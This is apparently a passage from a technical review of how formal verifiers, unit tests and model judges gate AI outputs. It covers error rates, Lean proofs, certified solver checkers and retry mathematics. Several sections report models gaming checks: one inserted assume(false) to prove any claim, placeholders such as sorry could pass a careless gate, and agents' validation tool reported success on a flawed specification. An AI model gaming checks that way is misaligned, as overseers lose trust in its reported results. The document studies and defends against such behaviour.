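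In Acar and Goldweber's method, a language model writes several candidate formulas and a solver sorts them by logical strength. The search starts from a strict formula and moves to a weaker one only if a language model judges that the extra cases it allows still satisfy the original sentence. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts those cases, since wrongly rejecting them leaves the rule stricter than necessary.

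The researchers tested this on 20 security properties from AWS, with experts judging the results. Their method never chose an unsafe formula. Taking the most common candidate gave an unsafe formula in 5 cases, and asking a language model to pick the most consistent candidate did so in 2. When the same model judged each formula as a whole, without the sorting, it chose an unsafe formula in 5 cases and rejected every candidate in another 6. The result is promising, but the sample is small: a method with a true failure rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. On 152 further statements, the researchers confirmed 3 unsafe choices, and there may be more, because they inspected only the cases a language-model judge had flagged.

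Other measurements vary widely with the model and the test. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small open models translate English sentences into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, using the solver Z3 to compare the results with reference translations. On the first try, Mistral-7B got 4.2% right, Qwen3-14B got 42.7%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's translations got 44.1%. The trained model's score rose to 55.2% when one correct translation in ten tries was enough. These figures are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

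*NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports 96.4% and 100% on two test sets of rules about the order of events. Its researchers first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. A sentence with two reasonable readings has no single correct translation, and users won't remove such sentences before asking a question.

A deployed gate has no reference translation to compare with, so it needs another sign that the translation is right. AWS's product has several language models translate the same text independently and measures how many of them agree. If agreement falls below a threshold that the customer sets, the product reports the text as ambiguous. A higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate verdicts. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) instead translates the formula back into English, formalises that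 English, and uses a formal tool to test whether the two formulas are equivalent.

Both methods catch random errors better than shared misreadings. If every model takes "two years" to mean calendar years when the policy means years of service, they will agree on the wrong formula. Hou and colleagues found that the correct translation was sometimes in the second-largest group of equivalent answers. Asking a model to explain the formula is an even weaker check. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models could explain an access policy consistently but fail to rebuild an equivalent one, and a small difference in such a policy can give access to people who shouldn't have it.

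AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the product, reports 99% soundness. This percentage was measured on the whole system, including the translation, so it does not make the system a sound verifier in the strict sense. If it is taken as precision, about one approved answer in 100 is wrong. That may be excellent for a question about parental leave, but it is far from the certainty that "mathematically sound" suggests when applied to the solver alone. The figure also means little without the answer rate, since a stricter agreement threshold can raise it by approving fewer answers.

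### Getting the right values to the verifier

Even with a perfect rule, the verifier needs the right inputs. Bhat and colleagues' *interwhen* checks unfinished reasoning, so it must extract them from free-flowing text. In the maze tasks, a language model identifies states such as the current position and the next move. Of about 12,000 states, 5 were wrong and 15 were missing.

That is an error rate of about 0.17% per state, but one answer can depend on many states. If a maze took 20 states, adding their error rates as before would put the chance of at least one extraction error at up to 3.3%. Most of these errors would do no harm, for instance because a later check would catch them.

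When a value is missing, the verifier returns "unknown" and the model continues unchecked. This keeps the system running, but a gate meant to guarantee correct answers should reject an answer if a value is missing in the final check. Otherwise, an unchecked answer can get through.

Extraction is much safer when the values come in labelled fields. Bhat and colleagues found no extraction errors in 14,587 tool calls, whose values ordinary code can read without a language model. They also found none in 398 values that a small language model extracted from users' messages, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 0.7%.

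AWS's product can miss part of the input too. Its documentation gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the product may mark the claim as valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the developer has to check that list. AWS also tells customers to define units precisely, so that "2 years" becomes 24 months, and warns against policies that need the translation step to compute or interpret a value.

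### What Lean checks, and what it doesn't

In mathematics, the usual verifier is a proof checker. Lean, the best-known one in AI research, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. People and AI systems usually build these proofs with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "try induction". Lean turns the result into a complete formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of Lean's logic and that the proof establishes the stated theorem. The tactics and the language model don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

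Some Lean proofs require trust in more than Lean's kernel. Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a project to verify Microsoft's cryptographic code uses tactics that run compiled programs, so part of the result depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands for a missing proof. A file containing `sorry` compiles with only a warning, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. *Ax-Prover*, a theorem-proving system by Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026), starts with an outline in which each step ends in `sorry`, then replaces the placeholders one at a time. But a gate that checked only whether the file compiles would accept the outline as a finished proof.

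*Ax-Prover* therefore has a separate verifier, which compiles the finished file and accepts it only if it has no errors and contains neither `sorry` nor the equivalent command `admit`. The compilation tool returns 0 for a clean result, 1 for an error and 2 for a warning. Since 2 can mean either an unfinished proof or a harmless style warning, the verifier also has to check the file itself. The part of the system that writes proofs has the same compilation tool but sometimes runs out of steps or stops with errors remaining.

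This design has two weaknesses. First, *Ax-Prover*'s verifier is a language model that could misread the compiler's messages, while a few lines of ordinary code could apply the same rule without that risk. Second, a search for two words does not exclude every shortcut. A generator could change the theorem or add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A stricter gate compares the theorem with the original and has Lean list every axiom that the proof depends on, which also exposes any hidden `sorry`.

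Generators do find such shortcuts. Philipp cites AlphaVerus, in which a language model writes verified Rust programs with earlier verified examples in its prompt. Without a filter, the model learned to insert `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept a contradiction as a premise, from which it can prove any claim.

A proof can also be complete and correct but prove the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks whether an account's balance, deposits minus withdrawals, can ever fall below zero. A language model represents both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and writes a Lean theorem stating that deposits minus withdrawals is always at least 0. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and the theorem is true for any amounts. The generator proves it in one line, the kernel accepts the proof, and the system tells the user that the balance can never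 fall below zero.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Lean Workbook contains about 57,000 mathematical problems that language models translated into Lean. The Lean Workbook paper reports that 93.5% of the statements were accurate after filtering, which would leave about 3,700 wrong ones, and Breen and colleagues cite later studies that still found errors of meaning. Some mistranslated statements are false, so the kernel will reject every attempt to prove them. Others, as in the account example, are much easier to prove than the original, and a gate will let proofs of them through.

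### Proving the verifier correct

A verifier's code can also have bugs, but a proof can help. Bhat and colleagues started with policy rules, such as one requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. For each rule, they had a language model write a formal specification in Lean, a verifier program, and a proof that the program returns yes in exactly the cases the specification allows. If the proof fails, the model tries again. Once it succeeds, a person only has to check the specification, not the program, against the written policy.

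On the telecom tasks, these proved verifiers gave a success rate of 83.77%, compared with 87.70% for hand-checked Python verifiers. Both sets included the rules learned from earlier runs and checks based on the user's request. The difference is four or five of the 114 tasks, a small loss in exchange for not having to review the code. But the proof shows only that the code matches the specification, so it would also have succeeded if the specification had said "at most 2GB".

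Philipp applied the same idea to the trusted core. Many verifiers depend on a solver, and solvers have bugs. If a solver reports that some conditions can all hold together, it can give an example that anyone can check, but it has no example to give if it reports that they can't. The second answer is usually the one that matters, because a verifier proves that a program is always correct by having the solver show that no counterexample exists.

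The remedy is to make the solver write a certificate, a list of small steps that a simple program can follow. Take these four conditions on two statements, *x* and *y*:

1. *x* or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

A certificate that the four conditions can't all hold needs two steps. The solver first writes "*x* is true, by 1 and 2". If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true, which breaks condition 2. The solver then writes "contradiction, by 3 and 4". With *x* true, condition 3 makes *y* true, which breaks condition 4. The checker doesn't have to search for anything, so it can be small enough to prove correct.

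AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the checkers and the proofs, and no person reviewed either. A person reviewed the specifications. The central theorems all say that if the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true:

| Kind of problem | What acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|
| SAT: conditions on true/false variables, as above (certificates in the LRAT format) | No assignment meets all the conditions |
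| SMT: logic with numbers and other data types (certificates from Z3) | No interpretation satisfies the input |
| Bit-vectors and floating-point numbers, as computers store them | The same, but for floating point with only one way of rounding |
| Answer-set programs: rules for search and optimisation problems (certificates from the solver clingo) | No solution exists, or the reported solution is valid, or it is the best one |

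Each kind except bit-vectors and floating point has two checkers. One comes from Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a small kernel like Lean's. The other is a faster Rust program that Philipp's agents verified with Verus, a verifier for Rust. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed to verify 20 pieces of software. These were the Rust checkers and 17 of Philipp's own examples, so the result doesn't show how well the checkers would work on other people's code. The checkers may also reject valid certificates, since they are proved sound but not complete.

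The project showed that ordinary checkers can accept wrong proofs. `lrat-check`, which is widely used, accepted a "proof" that consisted of the word "contradiction" with no reasons, even though the conditions could all hold. Another checker, `drat-trim`, read −010 as −8, because some programming languages treat a leading zero as marking a base-8 number, and then found a contradiction that wasn't there.

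### What still has to be trusted

A checker that has been proved correct can still accept a valid proof of the wrong problem. Philipp found this with Sundance, a new solver. The input assumed that *x* = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed that *x* = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported a contradiction, and wrote a correct proof that *x* cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's own proved LRAT checker accepted the proof. A checker can avoid this error by reading the original problem itself, as his SMT checkers do, but then the part that reads the problem must also be correct.

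That part also failed during a review, when two programs meant to read the same text split a specially made symbol differently and the system certified a false result. In an early version of one checker, someone could swap two commands so that it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and the program would still pass Verus's checks. Philipp knows of three bugs in Verus itself that let a false statement pass. Checking the solver's certificates doesn't catch these, because Verus sends the solver the wrong question and the solver answers it correctly.

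The remaining trusted components are Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that translates Rust, some of the programs that read the input, the code that prints the verdict, and the specifications. The specifications are about 2,500 lines each in Isabelle and Verus, compared with about 130,000 lines of proofs and code that the agents wrote. A person therefore has far less to review, but the review is still hard. One specification, which defines the language that Verus uses internally, failed four of its six reviews, even though the agents' own validation tool had reported full success every time.

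## How verifier errors reach the final figures

Most verifiers occasionally accept a wrong answer and reject some correct ones. How often the user gets a wrong answer can be calculated from these two error rates, how often the generator is right, and how many tries the gate allows. By this calculation, extra tries raise accuracy but also lower precision over a mixed set of questions.

### One question, N tries

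Take a single question. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is correct, *τ* (tau) the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. One try can end in three ways:

- The candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it. This has probability *a* = *τp*.
- The candidate is wrong and the verifier accepts it. This has probability *f*(1 − *p*).
- The verifier rejects the candidate. This has probability 1 − *s*, where *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the chance that it accepts anything.

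The gate stops at the first acceptance. For a correct answer to go out on try *k*, the verifier has to reject *k* − 1 candidates and then accept a correct one. If the tries are independent, the probability of this is (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1) × *a*. Adding up the first *N* tries gives

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \left(1-\frac{a}{s}\right)\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

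$$P(\text{refusal}) = (1-s)^N$$

The gate refuses only if the verifier rejects all *N* candidates, so the answer rate is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. The factor *a*/*s* is the precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It doesn't depend on *N* because every try draws from the same pool of candidates. An answer accepted on the tenth try is therefore as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first.

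Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. Then 27% of all candidates are both correct and accepted (*a* = 0.27), and 30.5% are accepted overall (*s* = 0.305), so 88.5% of accepted candidates are correct (*a*/*s*).

| Tries allowed | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 3.5% | 69.5% | 88.5% |
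| 3 | 58.8% | 7.6% | 33.6% | 88.5% |
| 10 | 86.2% | 11.2% | 2.6% | 88.5% |
| Unlimited | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 88.5% |

Retries turn refusals into answers at a fixed ratio of nearly eight correct to one wrong. No number of retries can get this system past 88.5% correct, so a stronger generator that is right 90% of the time does better with a single unchecked answer. Stroebl and colleagues draw the same conclusion about weak and strong models in general.

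### Many questions: accuracy up, precision down

Real question sets contain easy and hard questions. Suppose half are easy (*p* = 0.6), half are hard (*p* = 0.02), and the same verifier checks both.

| Tries allowed | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% | 3.5% | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 51.4% | 12.5% | 36.2% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 20.1% | 25.0% | 73.2% |
| 50 | 61.2% | 37.2% | 1.6% | 62.2% |

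Overall precision now falls as the budget grows, because a larger share of the emitted answers are for hard questions. At any budget, 96.4% of accepted answers to easy questions are correct, compared with 26.9% for hard questions. With one try, the verifier accepts an answer on 56% of the easy questions but only 6.7% of the hard ones, so about nine in ten emitted answers are for easy questions. With fifty tries, nearly every question gets an answer, and half of the answers are for hard questions.

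The central trade-off for any gate with an unsound verifier is that more tries yield more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Going from 10 tries to 50 adds about 6 correct answers per 100 questions and 17 wrong ones. Whether the extra tries are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Each rejection also makes it more likely that the question is hard, as Stroebl and colleagues show with Bayes' rule in a model with easy and hard tasks. In the example here, a question starts with a 50% chance of being hard. After one rejection the chance is 68%, and after five it is 98%. From the fifth try on, a newly accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in real programming tasks, where the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts.

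Precision measured with one try is therefore a poor guide to the same system's precision with fifty. A low acceptance rate on a question can suggest that many of the accepted candidates are wrong. For example, a verifier might accept every correct candidate and 5% of wrong ones. If it accepts half of the candidates for a question, about 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. If it accepts one in ten, 47% are wrong. An acceptance rate of one in twenty is what we would expect if every candidate were wrong. In a related result, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that, among questions on which a candidate first passes only when the budget reaches *N*, the expected share of false acceptances rises strictly with *N*.

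### Why false acceptances are worse than false rejections

The precision on one question can also be written as

$$\frac{a}{s} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{f}{\tau}\cdot\dfrac{1-p}{p}}$$

so it depends on the verifier only through the ratio *f*/*τ*. The next table gives the precision for *τ* = 0.9.

| | *f* = 5% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question (*p* = 0.6) | 96.4% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
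| Medium question (*p* = 0.3) | 88.5% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Hard question (*p* = 0.02) | 26.9% | 64.7% | 94.8% |

A false acceptance rate of 5% is tolerable on easy questions, but on any question that the generator gets right less than about 5.3% of the time, most accepted answers are wrong. To reach 99% precision on the hard question, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 5,400 wrong candidates.

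If *f* = 0, precision is 100% for any *τ* above zero, and false rejections only increase the number of tries. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) both derive that the average number of tries is 1/*s* with an unlimited budget. On the medium question, a sound verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates needs 3.7 tries on average, and one that accepts only 10% needs 33.

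False acceptances make a gate look faster because they end the search early. On the hard question, the verifier with *f* = 5% accepts an answer after 15 tries on average, compared with 56 for a sound verifier with the same *τ*. A developer who compared the two only on cost would therefore prefer the unsound verifier.

False rejections lower precision when *f* is above zero, because halving *τ* changes *f*/*τ* as much as doubling *f* does. On the medium question, either change lowers precision from 88.5% to 79.4%. But raising *τ* from 90% to 100% increases precision only to 89.6%, while reducing *f* to zero increases it to 100%.

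In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) found a similar asymmetry when studying how to divide a fixed number of tries among many questions. On the hardest set of problems, using a related model's past results to choose the next question raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Such gains survived a verifier that rejected 20% of correct answers but almost disappeared with one that accepted 5% of wrong answers. The false acceptance rate has to be well below the generator's own success rate, which is low on hard problems.

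#### When errors cluster on certain questions

False rejections matter however many tries the system gets in one case, when the verifier rejects every correct answer to a question. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happens in practice, but it does when language models write the verifiers. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for such verifiers, counts those that reject every test answer for their task, right or wrong. For each model tested, these verifiers produced 87.9–96.0% of all false rejections. In one further batch of 222 verifiers, about a third rejected every test answer.

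An average true acceptance rate doesn't show how a verifier's false rejections are spread across questions. If a sound verifier accepts two thirds of the correct answers to every question, retrying will eventually yield an accepted answer to any question the generator can answer correctly. If it instead accepts all correct answers to two thirds of the questions and none to the rest, accuracy can never exceed two thirds. Running a few known correct answers to each question through the verifier beforehand would expose this problem.

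False acceptances, by contrast, do less damage when they are clustered on a few questions. Suppose *f* averages 5% over many medium questions. If it is 5% on each of them, unlimited tries give a precision of 88.5%. If it is 100% on one question in twenty and zero on the others, unlimited tries give 96.4%, because wrong answers can be accepted only on the bad questions. Unit tests for programming contests are closer to the second pattern, with no false acceptances on most problems and many on a few.

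### Small budgets and mixed generators

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) generalizes the formula for *N* tries as part of a planning method called SPLIT. The method estimates the generator's and verifier's rates from a small labelled sample and uses them to allocate a budget.

Iyengar's system draws all its candidates at once and emits one of the accepted ones at random. This gives the same result as a gate that stops at the first acceptance. If each candidate has a random arrival time *u* between 0 and 1, the accepted candidate that arrives first is a random choice among the accepted ones.

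The same trick works for several generators. Suppose the system draws *n*ₘ candidates from generator *m*, which has its own values *a*ₘ and *s*ₘ. A candidate from this generator that arrives at time *u* becomes the correct final answer if it is correct and accepted, which has probability *a*ₘ, and no other accepted candidate has arrived earlier. Any other candidate, from generator *l*, stays out of the way with probability 1 − *s*ₗ*u*. Multiplying these probabilities, adding up the candidates and averaging over *u* gives

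$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_m n_m a_m \int_0^1 \frac{\prod_l (1-s_l u)^{n_l}}{1-s_m u}\, du$$

The product includes every candidate, so dividing by 1 − *s*ₘ*u* removes the factor for the one under consideration. With a single generator, the integral reduces to the earlier formula.

Adding a second generator helps most when it can solve the questions that the first one can't, but often it can't solve them either. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the success rates of two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, had a correlation of 0.80 across problems. Mixing the two models solved 1.6 percentage points more problems, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

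Iyengar also bounds how much accuracy false acceptances can cost. Compare the actual verifier with one that has the same *τ* but never accepts a wrong candidate:

$$0 \le \text{accuracy with } f=0 \;-\; \text{actual accuracy} \le N \times \text{mean } f$$

The proof compares both verifiers on the same candidates. They lead to the same choice unless the actual verifier accepts a wrong candidate. This happens on each try with probability *f*(1 − *p*), so the probability that it happens at least once in *N* tries is at most *Nf*(1 − *p*).

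With a mean false acceptance rate of 0.1% and ten tries, the loss is at most one percentage point, so the system behaves almost as if its verifier were sound. With a rate of 5% and fifty tries, the bound is 250%, which is useless because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points. In the mixed set of easy and hard questions, the actual loss at fifty tries is about 19 points, because accuracy is 61.2% and would be 79.8% with *f* = 0.

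By the same argument, the share of questions that get a wrong answer is at most *N* × mean *f*. This form is more useful for a gate because it limits how often a wrong answer reaches the user. Precision can still be poor if the system answers few questions.

### Moving the threshold

Many verifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no, for example a language model's rating of an answer from 0 to 10. The gate then accepts any candidate that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both *τ* and *f*. Plotting *τ* against *f* for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where the gate accepts nothing to the corner where it accepts everything.

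Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given question, the precision of a gate that keeps trying until it accepts depends only on *p* and the verifier's point on this curve. The line to that point from the origin, where the verifier accepts nothing, has slope *τ*/*f*, and a steeper line means higher precision. The next table shows an invented verifier at four thresholds on the medium question, with *p* = 0.3. The last three columns give accuracy.

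| Threshold | *τ* | *f* | Precision | Average tries, no limit | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 30% | 58.3% | 2.0 | 29.4% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 88.5% | 3.3 | 27.0% | 86.2% | 88.5% |
| Strict | 40% | 1% | 94.5% | 7.9 | 12.0% | 70.2% | 94.4% |
| Very strict | 4% | 0.1% | 94.5% | 79 | 1.2% | 11.3% | 44.6% |

The lenient threshold gives the best accuracy with one attempt, the medium one with ten, and the strict one with fifty. A strict threshold needs enough attempts to make up for the correct answers it rejects. Iyengar found this with a language model that scored fixes to real software issues. With one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

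Going from strict to very strict multiplies the number of tries by ten and gains nothing. The curve is straight near the origin, so *τ* and *f* shrink together and their ratio stays at 40. In general, if the curve starts at the origin with slope *m*, then raising the threshold further and further brings the precision towards

$$\frac{mp}{mp + (1-p)}$$

Only a verifier that scores some correct answers above every wrong one can avoid this limit. With a threshold between those correct answers and the wrong ones, *f* is zero while *τ* stays above zero, so precision is 100% and the average number of tries is finite.

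Results at lenient thresholds don't show where the limit lies, because they depend on the part of the curve near the corner where the verifier accepts everything, whereas the limit depends on the part near the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that these results are compatible with a final accuracy of anything from 0 to 100%. Even when the curve only gets flatter from left to right, these results can't distinguish a system that has stopped improving from one that will become perfect. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two verifiers of different sizes, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, did equally well when the system drew few candidates per question, but a clear gap opened with more candidates and stricter selection. A team that plans to run a strict gate therefore has to test it at that strict setting, with enough wrong answers to measure how many get through.

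#### A single number for the verifier

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the verifier by *τ* − *f*, known as Youden's index. For a gate that tries until it accepts, they derive a shortfall from perfect precision of

$$1-\frac{a}{s} = (1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{s}(\tau-f)\right)$$

This rearrangement of the precision formula shows that a verifier with an index of zero leaves the shortfall at 1 − *p*, the same as with no verifier. But the index alone is a poor guide to precision, and *τ*/*f* is the better number to compare for a gate. In the table above, the lenient threshold has an index of 0.68 and a precision of 58.3%, while the strict one has an index of 0.39 and a precision of 94.5%.

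Their wider analysis covers systems whose answers must stay statistically close to the generator's own. A gate makes every acceptable answer 1/*s* times as likely as before and every other answer impossible, so it breaks a tight limit on how far the answers may shift. They find three regimes. Under a tight limit, the gap to the best permitted system grows as the limit loosens. In a middle range, a good enough verifier can narrow the gap. Once the limit is loose enough, the gap stays constant, and an ordinary gate does as well as their more elaborate methods. Under tight limits, those methods sometimes emit a candidate that the verifier rejected, which a gate is meant to prevent.

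### Emitting the top-scored candidate

A system with scores can also use best-of-N, which emits the top-scored candidate instead of the first to pass a threshold. Iyengar's formula for this divides the scores into bands, from lowest to highest:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right) \times \text{precision in band } b$$

Here *R*_b is the probability that a candidate falls in band *b* or lower. The bracket is the probability that the best of *N* candidates falls in band *b*. The thresholds in the last table divide the same verifier's scores into four bands, if we leave out the very strict one:

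| Score band | Share of candidates | Correct within the band | Best of ten lands here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above strict | 12.7% | 94.5% | 74.3% |
| Medium to strict | 17.8% | 84.3% | 23.1% |
| Lenient to medium | 19.9% | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| Below lenient | 49.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Choosing the best of ten candidates gives a correct answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 86.2% for emitting the first candidate above the medium threshold. However, this method never refuses, so the other 10% of its answers are wrong.

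Combining the two rules works better for a gate. If the system emits the top-scored candidate only when it passes the medium threshold, accuracy is 89.6%, precision is 92.1%, and the refusal rate is 2.6%. But it has to draw all ten candidates every time, while a gate that stops at the first acceptance draws about three.

Whether a threshold or the top score does better depends on whether we limit the average number of tries or the maximum. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for curves that only get flatter, a threshold does at least as well as the top score for the same average number of tries. In the example, the strict threshold reaches 94.5% with an average of 7.9 tries, while the best of ten reaches 90.0%. But this average allows some questions far more than ten tries. If the system has to stop at ten, the strict threshold refuses 26% of the time and its accuracy is only 70.2%. Iyengar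 limited the system to 16 tries per software issue, counted refusals as failures, and found that the top score beat the best of three thresholds by 4.4 points. This is consistent with the proof, which applies when the two rules use the same average number of tries, not when they have the same maximum.

As the number of candidates grows, the precision of the top-score rule approaches that of the highest-scoring answers, which is also the limit reached by raising the threshold. The rule is therefore sensitive to a few wrong answers with very high scores. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top-scored answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers accepted by a language-model judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scored answer was correct about 43% of the time, worse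 than a single call to a judge (46–49%).

A yes-or-no check can also remove bad candidates before the scoring. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) has a small language model write code that checks each solution's arithmetic, then discards the solutions that fail and scores the rest. It proves that rejecting more wrong answers always makes the best of *N* more accurate in a simple case where the generator is right half the time. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that drew several candidates outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH. The selection formula still selects an answer when every candidate fails the check, so a gate would need an extra rule to refuse in that case.

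### When tries are not independent

All the formulas for *N* tries assume that, for a given question, the tries are independent and have the same *p*, *τ* and *f*. Fresh samples from an unchanged prompt fit this assumption well, as long as *p*, *τ* and *f* are the rates for that question.

Putting average rates into the formula overstates the gain from retries, as it did for GPT-4 on Blocksworld. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the average success rate of 27% implies a pass@10 of 96%, but Iyengar's problem-by-problem rates give 61%. Calculating the outcome for each question before averaging avoids this error. The verifier's rates should also be applied question by question, since a judge may be more lenient on some questions than on others.

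Some systems violate the assumption that candidates are independent. A generator at temperature 0 repeats nearly the same answer, so ten tries are little better than one. Candidates that share the first half of their reasoning also share its mistakes. Iyengar warns that duplicates and near-duplicates may bias SPLIT's predictions, especially for large *N*.

Verifier feedback changes the rates from one try to the next. A generator that receives this feedback may correct its answer, which raises *p*. It may also fix only what the verifier flagged and produce a wrong answer that passes, which raises *f*. Precision on a single question therefore varies between tries, and a false acceptance rate measured on first attempts may underestimate the rate on the fifth.

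The bound on wrong answers holds even when the tries depend on each other, because it only adds up probabilities. If *f*ₖ is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate on try *k*, the chance of emitting a wrong answer within *n* tries is at most *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ. But the designer has to measure the rate for later tries on the candidates the loop produces after the verifier has rejected the earlier ones.

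## Measured limits of unit tests and model judges

Calculating a gate's accuracy and precision requires the verifier's true and false acceptance rates. Researchers have measured these rates mainly for unit tests and language-model judges, and neither kind of verifier is close to sound.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Unit tests check only a few inputs, so a wrong program passes if it handles those inputs correctly. One exercise in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, is to return only the positive numbers from a list. CodeGen-6B, a small older model, wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point, turning 2.5 into 2. It passed because the test lists contained only whole numbers. For an exercise on sorting number words, Code Llama 7B wrote a program that dropped any repeated word, and it passed too.

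In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected programs written by models of different strengths for HumanEval and for MBPP, another set of basic programming tasks, with at least 200 programs per task and model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. They then ran the programs that passed the original tests on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks, and counted those that failed as false acceptances.

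Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Retries can't raise accuracy above the share of accepted programs that are correct, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many retries they were allowed.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The wrong programs also tended to be worse in other ways, such as ignoring an instruction about how to name variables.

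The extended tests also had faults. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP tasks because every program that had passed the original tests, from every model, failed the extended ones. This happened mainly because the checking code crashed on very large numbers. If the researchers had kept these tasks, those correct programs would have counted as false acceptances.

### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

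In October 2026, Iyengar repeated the analysis with published programs from 17 models on HumanEval+ and 10 on MBPP+. Stronger models had higher false acceptance rates, from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its false acceptance rate was 0.97 on HumanEval and 0.95 on MBPP, where 1 means identical rankings.

This result seems to contradict the 2024 one because the two studies divide by different totals. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The next table combines the two measured false acceptance rates with invented success rates, assuming that the tests accept every correct program.

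| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| False acceptance rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs accepted | about 14 | about 47 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |

A far larger share of the strong generator's wrong programs pass the tests, but it writes so few wrong programs that its accepted programs are still more reliable. Its wrong programs probably pass more often because they fail on unusual inputs that a short list of tests leaves out, whereas a weak model's wrong programs tend to fail on almost any input. A false acceptance rate measured with an older generator may therefore be far too low for a newer, stronger one.

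If a verifier gives a score, a designer can correct for this by setting the acceptance threshold separately for each generator. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on MATH-500. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Iyengar instead set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would produce.

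The larger model's answers get higher scores whether they are right or wrong, so a threshold tuned on the smaller model is too lenient. Raising the threshold solves the problem. Unit tests have no threshold to raise, so the only remedy is to write more or better tests. In both cases, the designer has to measure the verifier again whenever the generator changes.

### Correct programs that fail the tests

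OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents the opposite error. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each issue without seeing the tests, which come from the project's own fix. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

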